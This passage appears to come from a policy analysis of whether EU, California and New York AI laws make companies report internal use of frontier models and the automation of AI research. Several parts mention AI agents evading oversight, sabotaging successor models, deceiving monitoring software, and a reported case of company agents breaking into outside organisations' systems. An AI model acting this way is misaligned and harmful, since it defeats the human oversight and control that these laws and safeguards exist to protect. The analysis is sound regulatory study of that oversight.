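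The Commission's guidelines appear to cover some models that are never released. They give several examples of placing a model on the market, and one is using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An agent that maintains the code of a commercial chatbot would probably meet this test, and Anthropic would struggle to describe Claude as inessential to its products when Claude writes most of the company's production code. The case is less certain for a model that only runs experiments for a future product. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

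The opposing arguments rely on these provisions:

- Article 2(1)(a) applies the act to models only when a company places them on the market. Even if an internal agent is a regulated system, the Article 55 duties belong to models and might not follow.
- Article 3(63) leaves out of the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this describes an unreleased model that does AI research.
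- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development.
- Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, says the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are inessential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

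The legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026) concludes from the definitions, read together, that the act has a structural gap. It argues that the drafters had a finished product in mind, while the models that caused trouble in the summer of 2026 were still in internal testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the AI Office's powers extend in such cases.

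The exception for purely internal processes is of little use to a frontier developer. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives three conditions for it, the third being that the model is not one with systemic risk, and a frontier developer's best internal models will almost certainly be above the threshold for systemic risk. This condition follows another sentence of Recital 97, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The research exclusions in the Act's articles are a more serious obstacle to applying the law to unreleased models.

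### Pistillo's reconciliation

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that these provisions are consistent because they apply at different stages. Article 2(8) exempts the work of building and testing a system before anyone uses it for its intended purpose, but it does not exempt work done using the system. The act begins to apply when the company puts the system into service, whether for its staff or for customers.

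He then has to extend his argument from the system to the model inside it. A model needs access to code, computing power and other tools before it can do much research, so a company will normally have built it into a system. According to Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The exclusion in Article 3(63) applies only before a model is placed on the market, so it would end when internal use begins.

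This leaves the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the act elsewhere distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research and the exemption excludes any system with a second purpose. To tell the two kinds of research apart, he borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which treats experiments as scientific if they take place under controlled conditions and use less than a tonne of a substance a year. Under REACH, improving a production process is product-oriented. By analogy, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific. An agent that finds better training methods or makes the company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented, and the act would cover it.

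Pistillo also points to an odd result of the opposite view. If the act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models in them, it could regulate a company's weaker internal tools and exempt its most capable ones.

One weak point in the argument is its use of Recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles of a law, but a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo himself relies on this rule to reject a broad reading of Recital 109, which seems to exempt any model used merely for scientific research. A company could use the same rule to argue that the articles define placing on the market as supply on the EU market, and that a recital cannot extend this definition to a company's own offices. He would presumably reply that Recital 97 explains the definition without contradicting it, which is reasonable, but a court might not accept it.

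Pistillo admits that the line between scientific and product-oriented research is blurred. Scientific research can be as large as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. An internal model doing pure research might also discover a new training method that the company adopts for its products a year later. The "sole purpose" requirement makes this less of a problem in practice, because a general-purpose model that also writes product code would fail it, however scientific its other work.

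The Code requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and to give the AI Office a Model Report by that time. On his reading, internal use counts as placing on the market, so both would be due before staff started using the model for real work. Companies would then have a strong incentive to call the early months of internal use "testing", which Article 2(8) exempts, and it would be hard to say when testing had ended.

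Pistillo's reading fits the act as a whole better than the view that internal models are exempt, and the special treatment of systemic risk in Recital 97 supports it. But the reading depends on several contestable steps, and no court has ruled on them.

### Three cases

If a company uses a model internally for three months and then releases it in the EU, the release removes most of the doubt about whether EU law covers the internal use. The company must produce a Model Report, which has to cover those three months because it must say how people "have used" the model. The Commission also considers that a model's life begins with its main pre-training run and that the company must keep assessing the model's risks throughout that life. The two readings of the act differ mainly over whether the AI Office could enforce anything during those three months.

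The Commission's broad idea of a model can also cover later internal versions. If the company retrains the released model on private code and gives the stronger version only to its staff, the Commission regards both versions as the same model. The company may then have to update its Model Report if the model's abilities or use change materially, whereas the same retraining would not trigger a transparency report in California.

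If the company never releases the model but researchers in its Paris office use it through an internal agent, the act applies on Pistillo's reading, because the company has put a system into service for its own use in the EU and the model counts as placed on the market. On a literal reading of Article 3(63), the model is still only a research model and the company has no obligations. The Commission would probably ask whether the work was essential to a product, so the act would be more likely to cover a model that wrote production code than one that only tested hypotheses. The company could also avoid the question by denying the Paris office access.

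If the company uses a model only in the United States, the arguments from own use in the EU and from users in the EU both fail. The argument from outputs might still hold if, for example, American staff sent the agent's experimental results to colleagues in Paris who then used them. Pistillo gives a similar example. However, the rule on outputs applies to systems. His argument for extending the act from a system to the model inside it requires the company to put the system into service, which for own use means use in the EU. So even if the act covered the agent, the duties in Article 55 might not apply to the model.

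If no results reached anyone in the EU, the Commission would have to argue that a later model sold in Europe was itself an "output" of the American agent. The act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Counting an entire trained model as an output would be a much broader reading than these examples suggest, so the act probably does not cover this case.

The AI Office might still learn something about the American model indirectly. If the company used the model to build a successor and released that successor in Europe, the successor's Model Report would have to describe how the company developed it, including the training method and data. If an AI system had done much of that work, the company would find it hard to write an honest description without mentioning the system. But the AI Office would receive the report only after the work was finished,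 and a company that released nothing in Europe would not have to provide one.

### What the AI Office can demand, and what it has asked

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for models, through the AI Office, since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request documents and information, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

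Some of these powers suit internal use better than others. If a company has released a model in the EU, the AI Office can reasonably ask for more detail on how the company used it to develop other models, since the Code already calls for a description. An order to reduce risks could also affect internal use, for example by requiring better monitoring of research agents. Withdrawal and recall would achieve little against a model that was never on the market. A company could also refuse an information request about such a model, arguing that the act does not apply, and the AI Office would then get no answer until the dispute over scope was settled.

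In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and use its formal powers when these are not sufficient. The dialogues have been under way since 2025, so the Commission's AI Office may know more about internal use than has been made public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than thirty companies received requests, according to the commentary on Huxiu. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright,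 and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies.

In October Virkkunen gave more detail about the requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). They covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Constantin also cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems, and that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

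The AI Office has therefore asked what models do inside companies, at least during testing. None of these accounts mentions a question about how much research AI does or how much it speeds up progress. "Monitoring" could include monitoring research agents, but it could equally mean monitoring customers.

It is also unclear whether the act covers the incidents. Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority, and Pistillo's reading also excludes testing before a model's first use. The Commission would have a stronger case if a model involved was already on the market, or if staff were already using it for ordinary work. On Pistillo's reading, the Commission could more easily regulate a company's use of a finished model for research than a test that goes wrong.

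Later amendments to the act have not changed the position. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Omnibus, which the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems are a separate category, defined by uses such as recruitment. While the package was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission could still clarify its position on internal use by revising its guidelines, which it has said it will review as the technology develops. A binding answer would have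 to come from the Court of Justice, perhaps after a company challenged a fine.

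## Would the required reports show how far AI research has been automated?

The summaries that California, New York and Illinois require are about catastrophic risk, and research automation alone doesn't meet the three laws' definitions of it. A company could hand all its research to AI agents without making a mass-casualty or billion-dollar incident likely. Its summary could then be complete and accurate without mentioning the automation.

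Under the state laws, a summary can cover research automation only as part of an assessment of something else. Legislators could have listed it separately. Anthropic has proposed regulation with four categories of catastrophic risk, including AI that automates its own research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

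### How research automation could enter a summary

The reports are most likely to show how far AI research has been automated when they cover the risk that a model evades control. A developer's framework must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, and nobody can assess that risk without knowing something about the model's work. For example, a company's agents might write the code that trains its next model. To judge whether an agent could sabotage that model, an assessor would want to know what the agent can change without approval, how well it can hide what it is doing, and how much of its work people read. The answers would supply parts of at least two of the seven facts that an outsider would need: the permissions that AI systems have, and how much people review.

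Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long example of such an assessment. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that safeguards would probably stop several kinds of misbehaviour in internal use from ending in catastrophe. These safeguards include sandboxes (closed environments where agents run), reviews of proposed code changes, and software that later checks what agents did. Anthropic wrote the report under its voluntary policy, but SB 53's phrase "any assessment" seems broad enough to cover it. If so, the company owes California a summary, which would naturally mention permissions and monitoring.

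A second way is through later models. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the definition of catastrophic risk covers a company's development or use of "a frontier model" that contributes to an incident involving "a frontier model", and it does not require the two to be the same model. An internal agent might speed up work on a successor, which then helps somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic similarly says it monitors research automation because faster AI research could make every other threat arrive very quickly. An assessor who followed this chain would have to estimate how much the agent sped up the work. But a company could reply that it will assess the successor once that model exists, and nothing in SB 53 rules that out.

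A developer also has wide discretion to conclude that it has little to report, because the risk has to be "foreseeable and material" and the state laws define neither word. A company might decide that its agents lack the skill to deceive its monitoring software, call the remaining risk immaterial, and send the state a two-sentence report.

Risk and automation can move in opposite directions. A company where AI does a fifth of the research with hardly any monitoring may be in more danger than one where AI does nearly all of it and people check the results carefully. If a company improved its monitoring as it automated, it could report low risk every quarter, perhaps correctly, while AI's share of its research went from 20 to 95 percent.

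### What the developers' own thresholds measure

Each developer's framework determines what the developer assesses, so a company can choose to include research automation. Companies usually do this by setting a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, describes such a threshold as the level at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

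Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has such a threshold for automated research. The company can reach it in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall abilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
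- The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- The trend, if it continued, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's illustration, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. A year at double speed would multiply it by 81, because the second ninefold gain builds on the first. More generally, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by *g*, a year at *s* times the normal speed multiplies it by *g*<sup>*s*</sup>.

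An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and then settled on progress. The choice mattered because Anthropic estimated that it had already more than doubled its staff's productivity, so it would already have passed the threshold under the productivity reading.

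OpenAI and Google DeepMind defined their thresholds differently in their 2025 policies, which either company may have revised since. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a "high" level of self-improvement for a model whose effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The "critical" level was fully automated research, and the evidence for it could be either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one level for AI that had substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and another for a model that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

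A company whose progress had doubled because of AI would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold but be well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's "critical" level. Whether it had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on what counts as substantial. So if three developers each reported in a summary that they had crossed no research-automation threshold, California could not conclude that they had automated research to the same extent.

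A threshold also reduces a quantity to a yes or a no. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR later calculated it as 1.97 from the unredacted figures. From a summary with only the result of the comparison, California would have learned that the company had not met its threshold, which would have been little help in following the trend.

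The measurements also come late, because by the time test scores show that models are improving faster, the research behind those models is over. This is one reason to let a company count what it expects as well as what it has observed. Anthropic used that option in November 2026 when it announced that it had met the threshold. As Zinner points out, the company had written a day earlier that its newest model did not meet it, and both statements could be true, because the pace of research is a property of the company, not of any single model. The state laws mostly deal with models one at a time. A developer's framework must describe how the developer decides whether "a frontier model" has dangerous capabilities, and the transparency report covers one model. A company could test every model properly under these provisions without assessing the speed of its research as a whole.

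### Whether the thresholds are part of the legal documents

Anthropic's threshold is in a policy that the company describes as voluntary. The company wrote a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such plans. Anthropic says the framework sets tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. This list includes the risks most relevant to internal agents, sabotage and loss of control, but not research automation.

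This division affects what the state can enforce. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own frontier AI framework, which for Anthropic is the compliance document. If the research-automation threshold appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could ignore it without breaking that part of the law. A footnote in the Responsible Scaling Policy separates the two documents further by stating that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that Anthropic addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, elsewhere. SB 53 does not require developers to copy thresholds from their voluntary policies into their legal ones.

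Anthropic's voluntary policy goes much further on research automation than the law does. Under the policy, the company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Meeting the threshold also commits the company to pursue further goals from its safety roadmap, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. One of these is to keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and use AI to search them for problems. The company must also obtain an outside review if redactions in a report on such a model would prevent a reader from judging the report's conclusions.

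A state official would need a point of comparison to tell whether a company's legal framework was unusually thin. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides one such comparison, rating twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. SB 53 does not require a framework to meet criteria like these, but a low rating might at least give officials reason to ask questions.

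### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how the laws treat internal use: unclear scope, assessments at fixed points for systems that keep changing, and information that only the company has. Their analysis covers all internal use, from research to analysing customers' behaviour. The legal texts support some of their criticisms better than others when applied to research automation.

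Their main complaint about the scope of the state laws is that "extensively" is not defined. This may matter less than they suggest, because the word appears in only one item of the framework. The item on internal-use risk and the clause on summaries refer simply to "internal use", so they apply even to a model that five researchers tried for an afternoon. The meaning of "catastrophic risk" is a bigger obstacle to learning about automation. In Europe, so is the dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models.

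Relying on assessments and reports made at fixed times is a more serious problem. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day in February while also giving it new tools. By March its abilities may be quite different, but if the company's criteria treat each change as immaterial, it need not disclose anything new before the next quarterly summary. They add that one assessed system can split into several variants that develop separately. Faster research makes the problem worse, because if the rate of progress doubles, three months bring as much change as six did before.

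The EU Code ties updates more to events than to dates. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools or the company uses it differently. Kwon and Casper worry that a company could dismiss each small change as immaterial. The wording does not really allow this, because many small changes can together undermine the justification as much as one large change. But the company is the first to judge whether the justification still holds, and the AI Office may not know that the question has come up.

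Another trigger in the Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, is closer to research automation. Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to reassess its whole safety framework if the way it develops models will change materially and this could foreseeably make a model's risks unacceptable, and otherwise every 12 months after placing a model on the market. The reassessment must consider how the company develops its models now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. Handing most research to AI agents would surely be a material change. If the company then updated its framework, it would have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy and explain what had changed and why. But a company that expected no unacceptable risk could wait for the yearly reassessment, and if it then found the framework still adequate, it might have no changes to explain.

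The imbalance of information is the hardest of the three gaps to close. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which a regulator has to know that a system exists and that the law covers it before it can demand information about it, but lacks this knowledge when the system is internal. New York's disclosure statements will solve half of this problem by identifying which companies the state should ask. In the EU, if a company never places a model on the market, the AI Office would mainly have the company's safety framework, which only has to describe the company's processes at a high level.

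Sometimes even the company doesn't know that its research has sped up, and a duty to summarise assessments cannot reveal a speed-up that nobody measured. Before its planned share offering, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. Zinner reports that a week later it added that this had already happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the company's clearest evaluations had also stopped showing improvement, because its models had reached the top of the scale.

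### An invented example

This example uses a hypothetical but plausible large frontier developer in March 2027. It is based in San Francisco, has a research team in New York and customers in Europe, and has signed the EU Code. Its agents write 90 percent of its code, and its models are improving twice as fast as they would without AI help. It already uses its best model internally, four months before release. Its legal framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but has no threshold for research automation.

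The four-month delay matters more at double speed, because the company makes eight months' worth of unaided progress in that time. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's illustration, four months at normal speed would multiply the effective scale of training by about 2.1, and four months at double speed would multiply it by about 4.3. When customers get the model, the company's research may therefore be much further ahead of it than a four-month delay suggests.

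The company must send at least one quarterly summary to California and New York before the release. It could truthfully write that it had assessed whether its internal models could evade control, had found no sign that they could defeat its monitoring, and considered the remaining risk low. The states would not learn from this about the 90 percent, the doubled rate or the coming release.

The table shows what each document would have to contain about the seven facts. "Must" means that the legal text requires the information. "Might" means that the information could easily appear in something the text requires. "Need not" means that the company could write a complete document without it. The last two columns describe documents that are due when the company releases the model in July, and neither exists for this model before then.

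| Fact | SB 53 summary | RAISE summary | EU Model Report | Public transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unreleased models in use | Might | Might | Must, for versions of the released model; might, for other models | Need not |
| 2. Share of research work that AI does | Need not | Need not | Might; must describe the use, but without a figure | Need not |
| 3. Speed-up | Need not | Need not | Might | Need not |
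| 4. Ability on research tasks | Might | Might | Must, for tests relevant to systemic risks | Might |
| 5. Autonomy and permissions | Might | Might | Must, in outline | Might |
| 6. Computing power for AI-run research | Need not | Need not | Might | Need not |
| 7. Human review and failures | Might | Might | Must, for safeguards and their limits; might, for rates of review and failure | Might |

**Unreleased models.** A summary of a risk assessment would normally identify the models it covers, if only by codename. It need not include the date staff started using them or a comparison with the company's public models. In July, the AI Office should learn from the Model Report about any less restricted version that researchers have. The transparency report gives the release date, which customers will already know.

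**Share of the work.** The 90 percent figure has no obvious place in an assessment of whether a model could evade control, though a frank assessor might include it to show how heavily the company relies on its agents. In the Model Report, the company could write that its engineers use the model widely for coding. That statement would be true whether the share was 50 percent or 95 percent, and it might well satisfy the Code.

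The state documents do not cover the doubled rate of research unless the company treats the pace of research as a catastrophic risk. Two parts of the Code might cover it. Measure 7.5 applies to material changes in the overall risk, although its examples are technical discoveries. Measure 7.2 requires the company to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. If that justification assumed a certain time between models, faster research would be such a condition. A cautious lawyer could still find reasons to omit the figure.

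**Ability on research tasks.** If the company's assessment of loss of control tested whether the model could improve other models, the Model Report should include the results. A company that never ran such a test would have no results to report. The summaries of risk assessments in the state documents may not mention research ability.

**Permissions** are the most likely of the seven to appear in a state summary, because an agent's ability to escape control depends heavily on what it can access. The Model Report must include a high-level description of the model's "affordances", meaning roughly the tools and access through which it can act. This description could be as general as "the model can run code and use internal systems".

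The six-month development plan in the Model Report must cover the "assets" the company intends to use. These might include computing power, but the Code does not require the company to report how much of it goes to experiments that AI systems run. The state laws do not mention the subject.

**Review and failures.** Most arguments that a model cannot evade control rely heavily on the claim that monitoring works, so a state summary would probably mention that claim. The Code goes further and requires a description of every safety measure and its limitations. The company doesn't have to report what share of AI-written code a person reads in either case, though that would be one of the most useful figures in this example.

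New York's column is the same as California's for now, but the state's new office might use its rule-making power to change some of New York's entries to "must".

The AI Office might learn about the invented company earlier, through a report on one of its older models. A signatory must normally send an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The update must include the company's plans for developing that model and how more advanced models may differ. An update due in April could therefore describe, in general terms, a stronger model that was still three months from release. The company could skip the update if the older model's abilities, tendencies and access had not changed, or if the stronger model was less than a month from release.

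Companies can evidently report on the first three facts, at least when they choose to. Anthropic's voluntary report of August 2026 contained more about them than the state laws would have required. It described an unreleased model more capable than the company's Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to its products, and that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web.

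### What thin summaries could still do

Even a short summary has some value because the company isn't allowed to lie in it about catastrophic risk. The invented company can leave out its speed-up, but it can't safely write that people review all AI-written code if they read only a tenth of it, because that would be misleading about how it manages the risk. It would have to say how much code people actually review or leave the subject out, and an experienced official might notice the omission.

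Successive summaries could also show changes that a single summary would not. Suppose that, according to the March summary, staff approve every change to the training code, but according to the September summary, they approve only the changes that monitoring software flags. Neither summary mentions research automation, but together they show that agents have gained a good deal of freedom in six months. The company cannot revise the March summary because the state already has it. Officials could also compare both summaries with July's public transparency report, which must summarise the company's risk assessments of the same model.

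The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts part of this case in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It considers "mere transparency" insufficient, but credits the law with holding developers accountable to their own commitments. Anthropic argues similarly that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models improve or competition grows. This is a good argument for practices in the framework the law requires, but a weaker one for a research-automation threshold in a company's voluntary policy.

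Comparisons would be easier if the summaries had a common format. SB 53's findings call for "standardized" reporting, but the act sets no format for these summaries. A company could describe its monitoring in March, its test results in June and its staff training in September, and officials couldn't compare the three summaries even if all were accurate. Cal OES has to set up a channel for submitting the summaries and could perhaps add headings for permissions, human review and the models in use, but the act doesn't clearly oblige a company to fill them in.

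## Who receives the reports, and how soon?

Under SB 53, a company sends its internal-use summary to a single office, Cal OES, and nobody else has a clear right to see it. New York's office will be able to share its copy with other governments. The EU's AI Office receives much fuller documents than either state office, but the public sees only a summary of them. All three offices will often be reading about models that the company has since improved or replaced.

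### California

Cal OES coordinates California's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other emergencies. Companies file through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* lists the portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of the office that coordinates the state's cybersecurity work. The portal also takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public.

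Under the text of the act that Counsel Stack reproduces, Cal OES must then restrict the summaries to personnel "with a specific need to know the information". The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so Cal OES can refuse a journalist who requests one.

Cal OES may lack the authority to share the internal-use summaries with other parts of government. The act allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but this provision does not mention the summaries. The next provision, on public records, names all three, so a court would probably infer that legislators left the summaries out of the sharing provision on purpose.

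However, the need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" without specifying whose, so Cal OES could perhaps show a summary to a lawyer in the Attorney General's office who suspected that it was false. Without some such access, the Attorney General could hardly enforce the ban on false statements in the summaries. A legislator who only wanted to know how quickly companies were automating research would have a weaker claim to see one.

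California's Department of Technology could also use the summaries, but the sharing provision doesn't clearly entitle it to read them. From January 2027 the department must review recent evidence every year and recommend changes to the act's definitions, according to the Senate's floor analysis of the bill. The summaries would help it judge whether the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out something important, such as research automation.

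Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor. The report contains anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, but does not have to cover the summaries. In a year without a qualifying incident, it could be nearly empty even if every developer had automated most of its research that year. Because there are so few large developers, the office may also have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous. The Attorney General must issue a similar report on disclosures by employees.

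These restrictions bind the state, not the companies, so a developer could publish its summary on its own website.

### New York

New York's rules on access are slightly looser than California's. New York requires "reasonable" precautions where California requires "necessary" ones, and it allows access to staff who are "authorized to know" the information, without mentioning a specific need.

The rules on sharing differ much more. New York's office has discretion to send internal-use summaries and incident reports to "other governmental entities". It must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who enforces the act. The wording does not limit recipients to New York agencies, so they could include federal agencies or other states.

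*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would be a natural choice because the New York office that receives them is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The same companies will file nearly the same summaries in New York and California, so California's Attorney General might find it easier to get a copy from New York than from Cal OES.

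Sharing carries some risk of disclosure for the companies. The act exempts the summaries, and any report the office passes on, from New York's freedom of information law. But that law does not govern agencies elsewhere, so whether a summary sent to another state stayed confidential would depend on that state's rules. The office would presumably want assurances about confidentiality before sharing anything.

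The exemption also appears to contain a drafting error. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. Someone requesting a summary could therefore argue that the exemption does not cover it. That argument would probably fail, because section 1422 requires a confidential channel for the summaries.

New York's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028, a year after California's. It must cover incidents in the same anonymised form, but also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, any relevant developments, and any changes to the act that the office recommends. The office could therefore report, for example, that most developers now let AI agents start training runs without human approval. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity,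 public safety or national security, and companies would probably argue that figures on research automation are trade secrets. The office could defend a statement about the industry as a whole more easily than one about a single company.

### The European Union

Signatories of the EU Code give the AI Office their safety frameworks and Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires redactions to a Model Report. This exception could matter if the US government restricted what American companies may disclose about their most advanced research.

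The AI Office must handle the information it receives in line with Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential information. The Code also states that information about future developments is "subject to change". A company that tells the AI Office how it plans to develop a model over the next six months can therefore change those plans without having misled anyone.

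Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary need not include the description of how the company used the model to develop other models, which is the Code's most direct provision on research automation. The AI Office could therefore read that description in full while the public summary left it out.

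The AI Office can also ask for more than the company first sent. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their models, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and hand them over on request. They must also record the key decisions they make in managing systemic risk. If a company decided to let agents change training code without approval, the record of that decision might be more useful than the Model Report, but the AI Office would have to know to ask for it.

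### Employees as a source

Someone who works at the company may tell a government what the official reports leave out. California gives the strongest specific protection to "covered employees". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that a narrow reading might cover only part of a company's safety team, while a broad one might cover everybody who works on information security. The broad reading is plausible because the Labor Code has a wider definition of a critical safety incident. It includes theft of a model's weights that causes only a loss of property, whereas the company must report such a theft only if somebody dies or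 is injured. A security engineer could therefore be a covered employee because of a kind of theft that the company would not have to report.

According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. LawAI warns that companies may still work out who used the channel, particularly if they open it only to a small group.

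Other employees also have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models for safety. An earlier version of the bill protected them, but late amendments removed that protection, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The act does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press or post on the internet, even in an emergency.

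These protections are of limited use for research automation. Suppose a researcher knows that agents design and run most of the company's experiments. That is neither a violation of SB 53 nor, by itself, a specific danger to the public, so the researcher would have no clear protection for reporting it. But if the company has told Cal OES that people review all AI-written training code, and the researcher knows this is untrue, the researcher could report a materially false statement, which is a violation.

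But to do that, the researcher would need to know what the company had told the state. SB 53 does not require companies to show the summaries to their staff. LawAI points out that companies have a reason to tell employees when they have reported an incident, because telling them prevents needless complaints to the Attorney General. Companies have less reason to circulate a quarterly summary.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order temporary relief and award legal fees. The state penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

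The Attorney General may send an employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, none of which has a clear right to see the company's summary.

New York's RAISE Act contains no protection for employees, and it does not require an anonymous internal channel or a notice telling staff about their rights. Employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's in some respects. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and protects reports of significant danger even if only one person is at risk. A contractor who tests models may therefore be safer reporting a danger in New York than in California. In September, the New York Attorney General's office drew attention to a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office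 gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

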